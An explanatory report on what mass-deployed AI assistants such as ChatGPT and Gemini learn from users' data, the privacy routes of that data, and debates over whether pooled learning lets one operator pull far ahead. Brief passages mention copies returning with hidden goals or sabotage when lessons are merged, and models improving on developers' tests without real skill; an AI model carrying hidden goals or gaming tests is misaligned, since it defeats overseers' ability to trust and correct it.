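# Mass deployment of general AI systems: what they learn from their users and who gains power from it

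## How a widely used AI system gathers knowledge from its users

A general-purpose AI system is software that handles many kinds of tasks for many kinds of users, such as drafting a letter, explaining a blood test, fixing a computer program or booking a table. Most of these systems run on a large language model, a program that has learned from enormous amounts of text how to continue a text usefully. The operator is the company that runs the system and receives what users send, such as OpenAI for ChatGPT or Google for Gemini.

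At least two of these assistants have passed a billion users. ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). The Gemini app had more than 1 billion monthly users in August, according to Google's *More than 1 billion people are using the Gemini app every month* (2026). Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, repeated the billion figure in October, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). A monthly total includes people who open an app only once a month, while most weekly totals leave them out, so ChatGPT's lead in regular use is probably larger than the gap between these figures. Adding the two totals would count many people twice, because they use both.

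ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in less than four years, while Facebook took eight and a half years to reach a billion users, according to The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*. In February 2026, ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users, and 1.6 million people a week used OpenAI's programming tool Codex, according to OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone*. By late September, Codex and the office product ChatGPT Work together had over 35 million weekly users, and 2.5 million businesses used OpenAI's products, according to the Chinese technology site IT Home (IT之家, *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景*, 2026). Roughly one in twelve weekly ChatGPT users pays for it, according to Faisal's *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (2026).

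### What users hand over

Interaction data is everything that use of the system produces: prompts, files, replies, corrections, ratings, and the actions of agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools) and the results of those actions. Its contents vary a good deal with the kind of use.

In ordinary chat, users mostly give the system text, though less so than before. Google says 63% of Gemini users talk to the app aloud, and one in five sessions of its live voice mode also includes a camera feed or a shared screen. The system rarely gets reliable feedback on its answers. Users may click a rating, rephrase the question in irritation, or just leave.

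Coding provides more feedback. The system receives the program, the error messages and the result of each test, and it often becomes clear within minutes whether a change worked and whether the programmer kept it.

Office tools collect material that their users did not write. *Privacy Considerations with AI Tools*, a guide from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, gives the example of a notetaker that transcribes and summarises every video meeting. The data then includes everyone in the meeting, even people who have never opened an account with the operator. The guide also points to older software, such as grammar checkers and PDF readers, that has gained AI features and may now send documents to a cloud service with users barely noticing.

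Personal agents have the broadest access to users' information. OpenAI launched its own, called dots, in September 2026. Each has its own cloud computer, works around the clock and can connect to more than 4,000 apps, according to OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese version of the launch announcement. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* lists uses such as catching an unexpected rise in an internet bill and noticing that a television bought a few weeks ago has become $300 cheaper. To do this, an agent must see bills and purchases as they come in. Some users can also link their bank accounts. Digital Watch's *OpenAI tests financial data integration in ChatGPT* describes a preview for US Pro subscribers that works with more than 12,000 financial institutions.

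### One message, four routes

Suppose an employee asks ChatGPT for help with a complaint to human resources. She says her manager blamed her for a missed deadline, although she sent the file on time. What happens to this information?

A language model's reply is a function, *f*(*w*, *c*), of its weights *w* and its context *c*, usually with some randomness added. The weights are the billions of numbers that training has set, and they hold whatever the model has learned. The context is the text the model has to work from at that moment. A user's message can enter *c* in the current conversation. It can also re-enter *c* later through memory, be stored in logs without affecting *w* or *c*, or change *w* through training.

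Within a conversation, the model retains nothing from one reply to the next. Each time the employee writes, the software supplies the whole exchange again, up to some maximum length, and the model works from that. The manager's name and the date of the deadline therefore remain available during the conversation, but the model's weights do not change, and no other user's copy gains anything. However, if the employee has connected another app, relevant parts of the conversation may pass to that app's provider, which handles them under its own terms. The conversation may also shape the wording of a web search. OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT* describes both possibilities.

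The second route is memory, meaning stored notes or past conversations that the system consults when it talks to the same user again. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the sources can include past chats, saved notes, files and connected apps such as Gmail. Software adds whatever looks relevant to the context, so memory needs no change to the weights. If the employee asks for help with her CV a month later, the reply may take the quarrel into account even if she doesn't mention it again. It may also draw on her email if she has connected Gmail. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing agency's blog, quotes an OpenAI help page as saying that connecting Gmail can create an indexed copy of its content, which goes well beyond reading a single email at her request.

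Users largely control how long ChatGPT remembers what they tell it, but the controls are easy to get wrong. ChatGPT stores saved memories separately from chats, so a user who deletes a conversation about a dispute with her manager may leave behind a note that mentions the dispute. If she deletes the note too, OpenAI may keep a log of it for up to 30 days. The note can improve ChatGPT's answers only for her, not for other people with the same problem.

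Logs, the third route, are the operator's own records. Under OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026), the company collects the message itself, its time, the IP address, the device and the general location, plus which features the person used and any feedback on the reply. Staff or software can then analyse these records in bulk. They might count how many conversations last month concerned trouble with a manager, and in which countries, without anyone reading hers. Google's post about Gemini gives a flavour of what operators publish from such work: "busy parents" are 43% more likely to use voice for everyday tasks, and 38% of school requests come with an attachment. (Google does not explain how it recognised a busy parent. A survey is possible.)

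The company that runs the system gains this knowledge, which can range from statistics to the full text of conversations. OpenAI says it will not re-identify data it has de-identified unless the law requires it. It also monitors content for misuse and may disclose personal data to authorities to comply with a legal obligation. OpenAI removes deleted chats within 30 days, with exceptions for legal, security and fraud reasons, but this time limit does not apply to statistics derived from them.

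This employee may have more reason to worry about her own employer reading the conversation. If she writes from a work account on an Enterprise plan, her employer's authorised administrators may be able to retrieve it through a compliance tool. On the smaller Business plan, OpenAI says on its help page that administrators do not automatically gain access to private conversations. But it warns in its privacy policy that administrators of either kind of account may access the account's content, so she would be wise to assume that hers might.

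Other users benefit from the logs only when people, or software that people set up, act on them. For example, if engineers see that replies about workplace complaints get poor ratings, they can rewrite the system's instructions or add a feature, which improves the service for everyone.

The fourth route is training, the only one that changes the model. If she has a personal account and the relevant setting is on, OpenAI may use her chats and remembered information to improve its models. By default, it excludes business workspaces and, even with the setting on, data that ChatGPT accesses directly from connected Google apps, according to OpenAI's *Google App for ChatGPT Data Controls FAQ*. Roughly, a developer turns many conversations into examples or scores, computes which small adjustments to the weights would make the better replies more likely, and applies them. Her message is one of a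 great many, and its lasting effect is likely to be a very slight improvement in the model's ability to draft complaints. Models sometimes reproduce passages from their training data word for word, especially those that appear many times, but nobody can count on finding a given message in the weights, which contain no index of who said what.

This route is slow because training on users' data affects only the next version of the model. It is also hard to reverse. OpenAI's promise to delete chats within 30 days does not cover data it has already separated from the account for training, and deleting a chat does not undo changes already made to the model's weights. The effect lasts as long as that version is in use, and perhaps longer if the developer builds later versions from it or reuses the data.

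### Shared weights, and two kinds of learning

An operator serves a billion people by running many copies of a model at once, all with the same weights. When the operator replaces those weights, the change reaches everyone using that model, though not people using the operator's other models or business customers who pay for a version with adjusted weights. Human organisations have nothing quite like this, because a clerk who has handled 500 complaints must still teach the next clerk, which is slow and loses some of what the first one learned. Once a lesson is in a model's weights, every copy has it without further teaching.

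This is why the route a piece of information takes matters so much. In within-user learning, one person's use improves the service for that person. Memory is the main example, and dots are a fairly pure case because OpenAI promises that the longer someone works with a dot, the better it learns that person's preferences, ways of thinking and standards. In across-user learning, one person's use improves the service for everyone. This happens mainly through training and, to a lesser extent, through engineers who act on what they find in the logs.

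When people say that ChatGPT "learns from its users", their evidence is usually that it has adapted to an individual user, because that is what people can see. We can learn almost nothing from this about whether the model has improved for anyone else.

Brcic (2025), in *The Memory Wars*, emphasizes this contrast. Brcic argues that older technology companies grew strong by adding users, whereas an assistant with memory grows strong by holding deeper knowledge of each one, which makes leaving painful. This is usually called lock-in, where the prospect of losses, such as lost memory and habits, keeps a user from changing providers. That seems right to me as a description of the incentive. Brcic also makes a stronger claim, that the value of memory to the user grows faster than the amount stored, perhaps even exponentially. Brcic bases this on two rules of thumb about networks. Metcalfe's law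 ties a network's value to the number of possible pairs of members, *n*(*n* − 1)/2, and Reed's law ties it to the number of possible groups, about 2 to the power *n*. If memories take the place of members, 100 stored facts yield 4,950 pairs. But most of those pairs are worthless, since facts like the employee's quarrel and her taste in restaurants do not combine into anything useful. Brcic leaves measuring the real curve to future work, so exponential growth remains a conjecture.

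Across-user learning could create a data feedback loop, in which more users provide more data, the data improves the product, and the better product attracts more users. An operator in such a loop would extend its lead over rivals simply because it was already ahead. Each of these three steps can fail. The operator may be unable to use the data its users produce, or may not be allowed to. The data may add little to what the model has already learned elsewhere. A slightly better product may attract no new users if people cannot tell the difference or have reasons to stay with the product they already use.

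Large scale can also improve a product in ways that have nothing to do with data, so people can easily mistake these gains for a loop driven by user data. According to Ammon News, OpenAI wrote in its February announcement that "as usage scales, the product improves", and went on to name faster responses, higher reliability, stronger safety and more consistent performance. More revenue and more servers would account for much of that. The safety gains are the most likely to come partly from interaction data, since staff find out about misuse by watching it happen.

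### Knowing, finding out and acting

"The AI knows all about us" can mean at least three things, and they need separate evidence.

Saying that an AI system knows something about an employee who uses it can mean three things. It can mean that information in the model's weights or context changes its replies. It can mean that the operator's staff or software could use its records to answer questions about that employee or employees in general. Or it can mean that the system can act on the information, which requires tools and permissions, such as access to a mailbox or a payment card.

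Any of these can be true without the others. A model trained on a million workplace disputes may predict very well how they tend to end, but its developers could not read off from the weights who quarrelled with whom. OpenAI could look up the employee's message in its logs even if no model ever trained on it, and could use what it holds about her to choose the ads she sees, if she is on a plan that carries them. A dot would need access to her email to send the complaint, however well informed its model was, but it could do so using only what is in its own context, without drawing on anything other users have typed.

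Arguments about mass deployment tend to shift between these meanings, usually from "a billion people tell it things" to "it knows what a billion people know" and then to "it can use that". Each step may be true, but it needs evidence. The arguments also involve two separate questions. The first, about capability, is whether use by a billion people makes the system better at its tasks, and by enough that rivals with fewer users cannot catch up. The second, about knowledge of people, is whether that use lets the operator, or the system on its behalf, learn things about individuals and societies that nobody else can. The two can have different answers, since an operator that never trained on chats would still have the logs, while one that trained on every chat and then erased its records might have a better model but very little to look up.

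## The view that learning from deployment will put one system far ahead

Some writers think that across-user learning, if it worked well, would eventually make one system far better than its rivals, and better than human experts at most jobs. They base this on how easily copies of a model can share what one of them has learned.

### Pooled experience

K. Eric Drexler worked out much of the argument in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), written for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute three years before ChatGPT. If *N* machines send their experience to one developer, who trains a single model on it and sends the result back to all of them, they gather a given amount of experience in 1/*N* of the time one machine would need, and each machine's share of the training cost also falls to 1/*N*. Drexler noticed that discussions of AI since Alan Turing had instead pictured each machine as an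 individual that learns from its own life. *N* such machines cost *N* times as much as one and do *N* times as much good, but each takes just as long to become competent.

Drexler's example was the self-driving car. Tesla was then building about 100,000 cars a year with self-driving hardware and learning from the experience of the whole fleet. Drexler thought a car that learned only from its own trips could never compete.

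The most persuasive part of this argument may be that shared learning saves human attention. An agent that asked for advice whenever it met something new would exhaust its supervisor, but 100,000 agents that share the answers would each need to ask far less often. Similarly, if the developer fixes each new kind of error for all *N* agents as soon as one makes it, any particular agent has at most about a 1 in *N* chance of being the one to make it. The developer can also test each new version before release.

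In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (2023), Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, traces the advantage to hardware. He points out that a brain's knowledge depends on its particular neurons and dies with them, while thousands of identical digital copies can study different data and then share what they learned by averaging the changes to their weights. If every copy starts from weights *w* and copy *i* arrives at a change Δ*ᵢ*, all *n* copies adopt *w* + (Δ₁ + … + Δ*ₙ*)/*n*. When each change is a single small step of the simplest training method, and each copy has studied the same amount of data, the average is exactly the step that one model would have taken on all the data together. This equivalence is no longer guaranteed when the copies train separately for months before averaging their changes.

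Drexler's scheme already works on a small scale. In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), up to 96 robots practised jobs such as packing phones. Humans marked each attempt as a success or a failure and reset the scene. After a failure, software took the few seconds before it went wrong, searched the fleet's data for successful attempts that had passed through a similar moment, and gave those attempts more weight in training the shared model. Success at packing phones rose from 79.2% to 98.3% (from 25 failures in 120 trials to two). The researchers ran these trials on two robots that had contributed no training data, so the skill transferred between machines. Larger fleets generally did better, as one would expect, since each additional robot supplied more data.

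But all the robots in a fleet were doing the same task, and they had started from human demonstrations. The experiment doesn't show whether what one robot learns by packing phones would help another fold shirts. Drexler doubted that learning would transfer this way. It transferred poorly even between similar video games, so he saw little reason to train one undifferentiated system on both witty conversation and driving. He expected many specialised components instead. Language models have partly proved him wrong. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 that more pre-training (the huge first round of training on text) improves a model at more or less everything.

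### Every job at once

*Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (Patel, 2025) extends the idea from one task to the whole economy. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means roughly an AI that can do any intellectual job a person can. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts the podcast, begins by describing perhaps a hundred hours he spent trying to get language models to tidy transcripts and pick out clips. They were mediocre, but his main complaint is that they never improved. His human editors notice small things and work out what the audience likes, whereas a model adapts to his taste halfway through a session and loses what it learned when the session ends.

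He thinks written notes don't solve this. He imagines teaching the saxophone by letting a student make one attempt, sending her away, and giving the next beginner a page of notes on what went wrong. No page of notes would be good enough, because players have to learn some of the skill by playing.

In this argument, developers eventually give models continual learning, the ability to keep acquiring lasting skills from their own work after release. Copies of one model take jobs throughout the economy and learn them as new employees do. Unlike employees, they merge what they have learned, so a single model is in effect learning every job in the world. Patel writes that such a model "might functionally become a superintelligence quite rapidly", even if nobody improves its algorithms. (A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than the best humans.) He calls this a broadly deployed intelligence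 explosion and thinks it could happen even if the better-known route, in which AI automates AI research, fails.

On this view, the system's advantage is its breadth, and no single copy needs to be cleverer than a good professional. The same model would know tax law, plumbing and hospital rotas, and could use all three on one problem. Sutskever similarly describes superintelligence as a "superintelligent 15-year-old", an eager student who knows little at first and goes out to learn to be a programmer or a doctor. He put its arrival 5 to 20 years away. Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn white-collar work as easily as a person does. In 2025 it could not, and Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* counts this among the biggest obstacles to truly general models.

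The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz counters in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* that even models that can't learn on the job would transform the economy, because people would build their work around what the models can do. If so, the first model to learn on the job would be less likely to get far ahead, because its rivals would remain useful for a good while.

### Lessons that exist only outside the data centre

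An operator might hope to skip the slow part by having AI improve itself inside the company until it is good at everything. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that this would fail. Models get good at what they can practise, Tom Reed says, and for most work they have nothing to practise on. Programming is the exception, because the internet is full of actual programs. For most other jobs it holds advice and commentary, and learning from those is like training a chess computer on newspaper columns about chess. Reed's version is that there is "no Github for closing a Series B". (GitHub is a site where programmers share code, and a Series B is an early round of investment in a start-up.)

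Reed thinks a better algorithm could not make up for this, because even a sample-efficient learner, which needs few examples, learns nothing without any. He thinks simulation fails too, because a simulator could produce useful practice in selling, for example, only if it already knew how customers would respond, and customers reveal this only when someone makes them a real offer. Reed takes this point from the economist Friedrich Hayek. He expects that an AI without contact with the real world would only get better at its developers' tests, and that the developers would mistake its scores for skill. This is why his title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. Something like this has already happened in programming, where human maintainers would reject almost half of the AI-written changes that automatic graders accept on the test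 SWE-bench.

Reed admits that his claim about missing data is partly a guess, and for much office work it looks too strong. Contracts, court filings and long email threads record a fair amount about how people negotiate. The claim is more convincing for winning an election or designing a drone for the front line. Reed also accepts that an AI company can learn programming, and some legal and marketing work, from its own staff. It could gather other experience by opening factories and paying the workers to wear cameras, he adds.

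If Reed is right, a system has to work in the world to get far ahead, which favours operators with many users. But one operator won't necessarily win. Reed also concludes that whoever holds records of real economic activity has more power than they realise. A hospital group or an engineering firm with such records could sell them to several operators, or to none.

### A hundred thousand years of work

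Suppose an operator puts 100,000 copies of an AI system to work for a year, 100 in each of 1,000 occupations. Together they gather 100,000 years of experience, equal to about 2,500 human careers of roughly 40 years each.

The figure is less impressive than it sounds because each occupation's 100 years of experience, or two and a half careers, consists entirely of first years on the job. More copies can collect experience faster, but the results of their decisions take just as long to appear. A copy that chooses the roofing for a school will not find out within the year whether the roof leaks after ten winters. Copies that join projects at different stages would together see more of the cycle, but none would see the results of its own early decisions.

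Even then, the total matters only if the lessons get back to the shared model. That requires a record of what each copy tried and whether it worked. Humans marked every attempt the robots made, but an agent that drafts a sales pitch may never receive the client's reason for saying no.

Lessons also have to be useful beyond the job where a copy learned them. A copy that handles workplace complaints might learn how to set out a clear timeline, which helps almost everywhere. It might also learn that one particular manager never reads past the first paragraph, which is useful only for dealing with that manager. In a later essay, *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel argues that people underrate how much of most jobs consists of company-specific skills. That makes learning on the job more valuable to each customer but leaves the copies with less to share.

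Many copies will also learn the same lessons. If each copy has a chance *p* of meeting a given lesson in a year, the chance that at least one of *N* copies meets it is 1 minus (1 − *p*) to the power *N*. If a lesson turns up once in 1,000 years of work, an operator with 10,000 copies is practically certain to find it within a year, and another 90,000 copies add almost nothing. If it turns up once in a million years of work, 100,000 copies have about a 10% chance of finding it in a year, and a million copies have about a 63% chance. So an operator with a million copies gains little over a rival with 100,000, except in rare lessons. Those matter a great deal in medicine or aircraft maintenance, and probably much less in making slides.

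Merging is the hardest condition to meet. In *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models*, Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026) averaged the weight changes of specialist models trained from a shared base and tested the results. Seven of the 22 merged models scored well below the base model. In one case, a mathematics specialist scored 84.4% on school word problems and a programming specialist 81.8%, but the merged model scored 22.0%. Training had moved the same weights in different directions in the two specialists. A repair that keeps only changes large enough to stand out from this disagreement raised the merged model's score to 81.4%. On harder problems, though, the repaired model scored only 30.2%, against the mathematics specialist's 53.6%.

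Worse for the strong view, copies that learn a lot on the job may be harder to combine than copies that learn little. Lee and colleagues trained one specialist model on Japanese text and another on medical abstracts. More intensive training improved each at its own subject but ruined the model made by averaging the two. In *Towards Continual Learning* (2026), the damage grew as researchers added together specialists in science, medicine and finance, although a more restrictive training method let them combine better. These experiments involved only a handful of specialists, whereas the example has 1,000 occupations.

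An operator could avoid averaging weights by pooling the copies' experience and training one model on it, as Drexler's scheme does and as the robot researchers did. The AI researcher Beren Millidge made a similar suggestion to Patel, in which agents go out to work and a "hive mind" model periodically trains on what they bring back. This is probably safer, but it makes good records even more important, because anything a copy learns but doesn't record never reaches the shared model.

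Pooling what copies learn can spread harm as well as skill. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), warned on the Dwarkesh Podcast in September 2025 that a returning copy could bring back viruses or hidden goals along with its lessons. Testing before release helps only with problems the testers think to look for.

Some made-up fractions illustrate how much these conditions matter. If the operator records half of the lessons, a fifth of those are useful elsewhere, a tenth of those are new and merging preserves half of what remains, 100,000 years of work shrink to 500, which is still 12.5 careers. But today's models also need far more practice than people do. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the AI 2027 forecasting scenario, suggests in a comment on Patel's later essay that an AI workforce might need 1,000 times as much data as a person to get good at something.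 At that rate, 500 years of work would teach it as much as a person learns in six months. Kokotajlo is more optimistic than this estimate implies, because tens of thousands of copies could collect the data in parallel and so learn most jobs faster than people do. He makes an exception for skills like winning a war, since nobody can send 1,000 copies into 1,000 different wars.

### Why the first company might not run away

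By December 2025, Patel himself did not expect runaway gains for the first company to make progress on continual learning. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* still predicts that AIs will merge what they learn within a decade or two, but he expects the ability to develop gradually, as learning from context has. GPT-3 showed in 2020 that a model could pick up a task from a few examples in its context, and developers have been improving on that ever since. He expects continual learning to start in a crude form and perhaps take another 5 to 10 years to reach human level, with rivals studying and copying each release.

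Patel also expects diminishing returns. The first 1,000 AI consultants would each learn a great deal, the next 1,000 less, and he doubts that the millionth would see anything important that the other 999,999 had missed. Finally, he says that earlier feedback loops, such as the one from chat users, had done little to reduce competition, and that the leading three companies changed places every month or so. He does not know why, but suggests staff poaching, rumours or reverse engineering as possible reasons.

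That record is Patel's best evidence, but it comes from a period when models did not learn on the job, so it is weak evidence of what happens once they do. Copying is also a limited defence, because a rival that copies the method six months late still lacks six months of experience. The rival soon catches up if returns to experience diminish quickly, but otherwise it may never do so. Much of Patel's reassurance therefore depends on diminishing returns.

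Patel had put the argument to two industry leaders that November. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, granted on the Dwarkesh Podcast that if one model were the most widely deployed, saw all the data and learned continuously, it would be "game set match". But he didn't believe this would happen, because customers use several models, much as they use several kinds of database, and no model would gain this advantage in every field and region at once. Microsoft sells computing power for many companies' models, so this future would also suit it. Sutskever called Patel's case "a valid argument" but had a strong intuition that companies would specialise. One would become superb at litigation, and others would not want to pay to learn it all again. This sounds like a world with an entrenched leader in each field. Patel replied that the first company with a general learner could put a copy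 in every field, and Sutskever had only his intuition to offer in response.

By August 2026 Patel had partly returned to this view. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he expects the returns to being ahead to accelerate once deployment becomes part of training. Companies would then hurry to release their best models. Anthropic used its model Mythos internally for four months before releasing it. Under continual learning, such a delay would mean losing four months of lessons to competitors. Operators might pay customers to share difficult work, or keep the best models from those who refuse.

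Like Brcic, Patel predicts strong lock-in. But lock-in needs only within-user learning, and it would protect an operator's income even if the shared model learned nothing from anyone. Patel concedes that merging many customers' separately trained versions may be harder than updating one of them, and says only that this too will be solved in time. Given Lee and colleagues' results, that seems a large assumption to accept without more evidence.

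For use alone to put one system far ahead, all of these would have to be true:

1. Models can acquire lasting skills from ordinary use, at a price operators can afford.
2. Use teaches things that developers cannot get more cheaply from existing text, hired experts, simulation or automated research.
3. Additional users keep supplying valuable lessons, even when an operator already has hundreds of millions.
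4. Lessons from one workplace help in others, and developers can combine them without damaging older skills or letting in sabotage.
5. Customers and the law allow the operator to pool what its copies learn.
6. Rivals cannot catch up by copying the method, buying similar data or specialising.

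## The views that user data will matter little to capability

Patel's argument depends on users supplying lessons that an operator can't get more cheaply elsewhere. Some economists and lawyers who study competition doubt this because they think data is too plentiful for any company to monopolize. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) gives a different reason for doubt, predicting that AI research inside one company will produce systems that need far less data and that the company can collect whatever is missing afterwards.

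### Plenty of data to go round

Varian (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Economics, and Industrial Organization*, disputes the saying that data is the new oil. Data is nonrival, meaning that any number of firms can use the same data at once, unlike a barrel of oil, which only one firm can burn. Varian therefore thinks policymakers should worry less about who owns data than about who has access to it, and he lists nine ways to get it.

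One way for a newcomer with no data to get some is to offer a service that collects it. When Google began work on voice recognition, it had no experts or recordings. It hired experts, who came up with a telephone directory that people could talk to. When a caller asked for Joe's Pizza, the system offered a number, and what the caller did next showed whether the system had recognized the request correctly. Google trained its software on millions of these requests, so across-user learning also worked rather well in this case.

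Nonrival data is still easy to keep secret. Google's competitors could have used those recordings without taking anything away from Google, but they would have needed Google's permission. Jones and Tonetti (2018), in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, conclude that nonrivalry leads to increasing returns and that society may gain a lot when firms share data. If firms don't share, an operator that already sees a billion people's conversations may capture some of those gains alone.

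*Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* (Abbott and Marar, 2026) argues that new developers of generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, pictures and so on, can get data without having many users. They can scrape the web, download free collections such as Common Crawl, license books and articles, or buy from data brokers, who have a strong incentive to sell to more than one customer. Developers can also pay experts to create training material. According to Forethought, OpenAI reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers around $150 an hour to build financial models for its systems to learn from.

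Another substitute is synthetic data, examples that software generates to resemble real ones. Abbott and Marar admit that these inherit the faults of the sample they imitate and can't replace real data entirely. Models trained too heavily on other models' output gradually get worse, an effect called model collapse. Abbott and Marar expect better techniques to help. They also think choosing data well matters more than having a lot of it. They say 100,000 varied faces would be better than a million faces of one sex or race for training a system to recognise faces in a large American city.

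More of the same data also helps less and less. Varian gives the example of a program that learns to tell apart 120 breeds of dog. It becomes more accurate with more photographs, but at a decreasing rate. In the ImageNet competition, where programs name what is in a picture, better algorithms, hardware and expertise reduced error rates for several years while the number of training pictures stayed the same. Manne and Auer (2024) conclude in *From Data Myths to Data Reality* that having the most data matters less than having enough, and that many firms may be able to get enough.

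Data can also become outdated. Abbott and Marar note that developers must keep refining their models as information and users' demands change, which implies that old conversations lose value. This weakens the market position of an operator that relies on conversations it has already collected. But it also makes a steady supply of new conversations more valuable, and the operator with the most users has the largest supply.

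Varian objects even to the phrase "data network effects", which lawyers and regulators use for roughly what this report calls a data feedback loop. Varian sees this as ordinary learning by doing, and a company gains nothing from data it doesn't use. Yet learning by doing can be a large advantage. Varian quotes a rule of thumb that unit costs fall by 10% to 25% each time output doubles. By that rule, a firm that had produced eight times as much as its rival would have unit costs 27% to 58% lower.

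Manne and Auer's best evidence is the success of ChatGPT, which appeared in 2022. Google had an enormous amount of data, and Meta had perhaps the world's largest collection of actual chats, yet the little-known OpenAI produced the first hugely successful chatbot. Google had once overtaken Yahoo with fewer users and less data, and Uber had no customer data when it began competing with taxi firms.

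These cases show that a better product can beat a rival with more data. They are weaker evidence about interaction data, because in 2022 nobody had much of it from chatbots people wanted to use. Messages between friends on Facebook don't record people asking a machine for help, rejecting its answer and trying again. If having the right kind of data matters most, as Abbott and Marar argue, chatbot conversations may well be the right kind, and OpenAI and Google each now have about a billion people producing them.

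The sceptics also point out that customers can leave. Unlike users of a social network, they don't need to be on the same service as their friends. Abbott and Marar add that businesses can write software that sends each request to whichever model suits it. This helps a business with good engineers more than it helps someone whose assistant has stored two years of information about their life.

Much of this literature addresses the legal question of whether data counts as a barrier to competition. In *AI, Antitrust, and the Mirage of Data Dominance* (2026), a summary for the competition-law blog Truth on the Market, Alden Abbott argues that a barrier matters only if it durably keeps rivals from entering, expanding and limiting a leader's power. Manne and Auer add that data improves products, so calling it a barrier comes close to complaining that a company's product is too good. Both points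 could be correct even if one operator's system remained noticeably better than the others for years.

Most of these authors have ties to companies with an interest in the answer. Varian was Google's chief economist at the time, which he discloses. Manne and Auer work mainly for the International Center for Law and Economics, which has received money from Amazon, Facebook, Google and others, according to Truth on the Market's disclosure page. Manne also worked for Microsoft from 2006 to 2009. Abbott and Marar wrote for the Mercatus Center, a privately funded free-market think tank at George Mason University. These ties are a reason to check the choice of historical examples carefully, since nearly all of them are about a data-rich firm losing.

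### Three kinds of shortage

The dog example works because the list of breeds is fixed. Another photograph of a beagle teaches the program very little, but the first photograph of a breed it has never seen may teach it a lot. A general-purpose system constantly has to deal with kinds of cases it has not seen before.

Forethought distinguishes between shortages of data quantity, quality and coverage. A shortage of quantity means developers need more of what they already have, such as more Wikipedia articles. A shortage of quality means they have examples of a skill but need better ones, such as experts' step-by-step solutions to hard mathematical problems. A shortage of coverage means the data doesn't show the skill at all. For example, developers may have thousands of finished spreadsheets but no record of how an expert builds one.

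The sceptics' argument about diminishing returns is mainly about quantity. Reed's argument that most jobs have left no usable record is about coverage, and Forethought largely agrees with him that AI companies lack this data. They disagree about whether the companies need it before AI can become extremely capable. (Forethought is a research group that runs on donations. Longview Philanthropy and Coefficient Giving have endorsed it, according to *Forethought has room for more funding*.)

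Forethought expects AI to progress in three phases that overlap somewhat. In the first, scaling, developers continue roughly as they do now until AI matches humans at AI research. The second is a software intelligence explosion, in which AI quickly improves AI inside a data centre, without much growth in hardware. In the third, broad deployment, AI learns thousands of particular jobs from data about each one.

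A shortage of data could significantly delay scaling. Developers already gain less from larger training runs because data is limited in quantity and quality, and very little data shows good judgement in research. Companies may have to record their own researchers' screens, or build practice tasks for most of what researchers do.

Forethought expects two slowdowns during the explosion itself. The first is in improving data. Developers now do this largely by extracting what human experts know, but an AI that is better than the experts would have to produce better examples itself, by thinking for longer or by setting itself problems whose answers it can check. The second, the "paradigm tax", comes from AI's own inventions. Models can work with today's methods because people have written millions of posts and programs about them. If AI invents a new method, there will be no such material to learn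 from, and AI may for a while be worse than humans at using it.

According to Forethought, neither problem stops progress from accelerating. Suppose AI would otherwise take four months to go from human level to somewhat above it, and one more month to reach superintelligence. If shortages make every step take 50% longer, the steps take six months and six weeks, and the later one is still much faster. This assumes the slowdown is about the same for both steps. If the later step took six times as long, it would also last six months and progress would not accelerate. Forethought sees no reason for the slowdown to grow, since neither step can draw on human examples. It would be surprised if the whole explosion took more than twice as long.

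### Chess, Go and everything else

Forethought expects that by the end of the explosion, AI will learn from as little data as people do, or less. Today's language models train on 100,000 to a million times as much text as a person processes in a lifetime, but human brains prove that learning from far less is possible. A teenager needs about 20 hours of practice to learn to drive, according to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, while Waymo's self-driving cars needed far more.

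Forethought argues that a learning algorithm developed on computer tasks could also work for other tasks, and that people who doubt this confuse the algorithm with the networks it trains. A network trained on chess data is bad at Go, but the same algorithm can produce a network that plays Go superbly if it is given Go data. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero algorithm produced strong networks for both games. The network design behind language models, which researchers developed for text, also works for pictures, sound and robots. Similarly, the human brain, which evolved for hunting on the savanna, can do string theory.

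This is a good argument about *A*, but AlphaZero still needed *D*, which it generated by playing against itself. Self-play works in Go because the rules are short and every game has a winner. Nobody can practise running a hospital this way a million times overnight. Transformer mentions Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's case study of self-driving cars, whose developers followed a path similar to AlphaZero's but took decades instead of hours, because safety limits how quickly a car can learn from its mistakes.

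Reed also questions how researchers confined to a data centre could tell which of two learning algorithms was better without a wide range of real problems to test them on. Forethought suggests developing an algorithm on programming and mathematics, then testing it on very different computer tasks, such as *World of Warcraft*, specialist accounting software and complicated government IT systems, plus a few real jobs. An algorithm that handled all of these would probably handle many other tasks, though it would still need examples of each job.

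### A thousand people with cameras

Forethought thinks that collecting those examples would not take long if everyone cooperated. If 1,000 people in each job recorded their screens and wore cameras on their heads for four months, AI would have 300 years' worth of experience of that job. The exact figure is about 333 years, or just over eight 40-year careers. Covering 1,000 occupations would take a million people, and paying each of them $5,000 (a made-up figure) would cost $5 billion. That isn't absurd, given that AI companies already spend billions a year on outside data, according to Transformer.

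These recorded years would have one advantage over the years of experience that copies of an AI would gather in their first year at work, because people at every stage of a career could take part. But no recording would follow a decision for more than four months.

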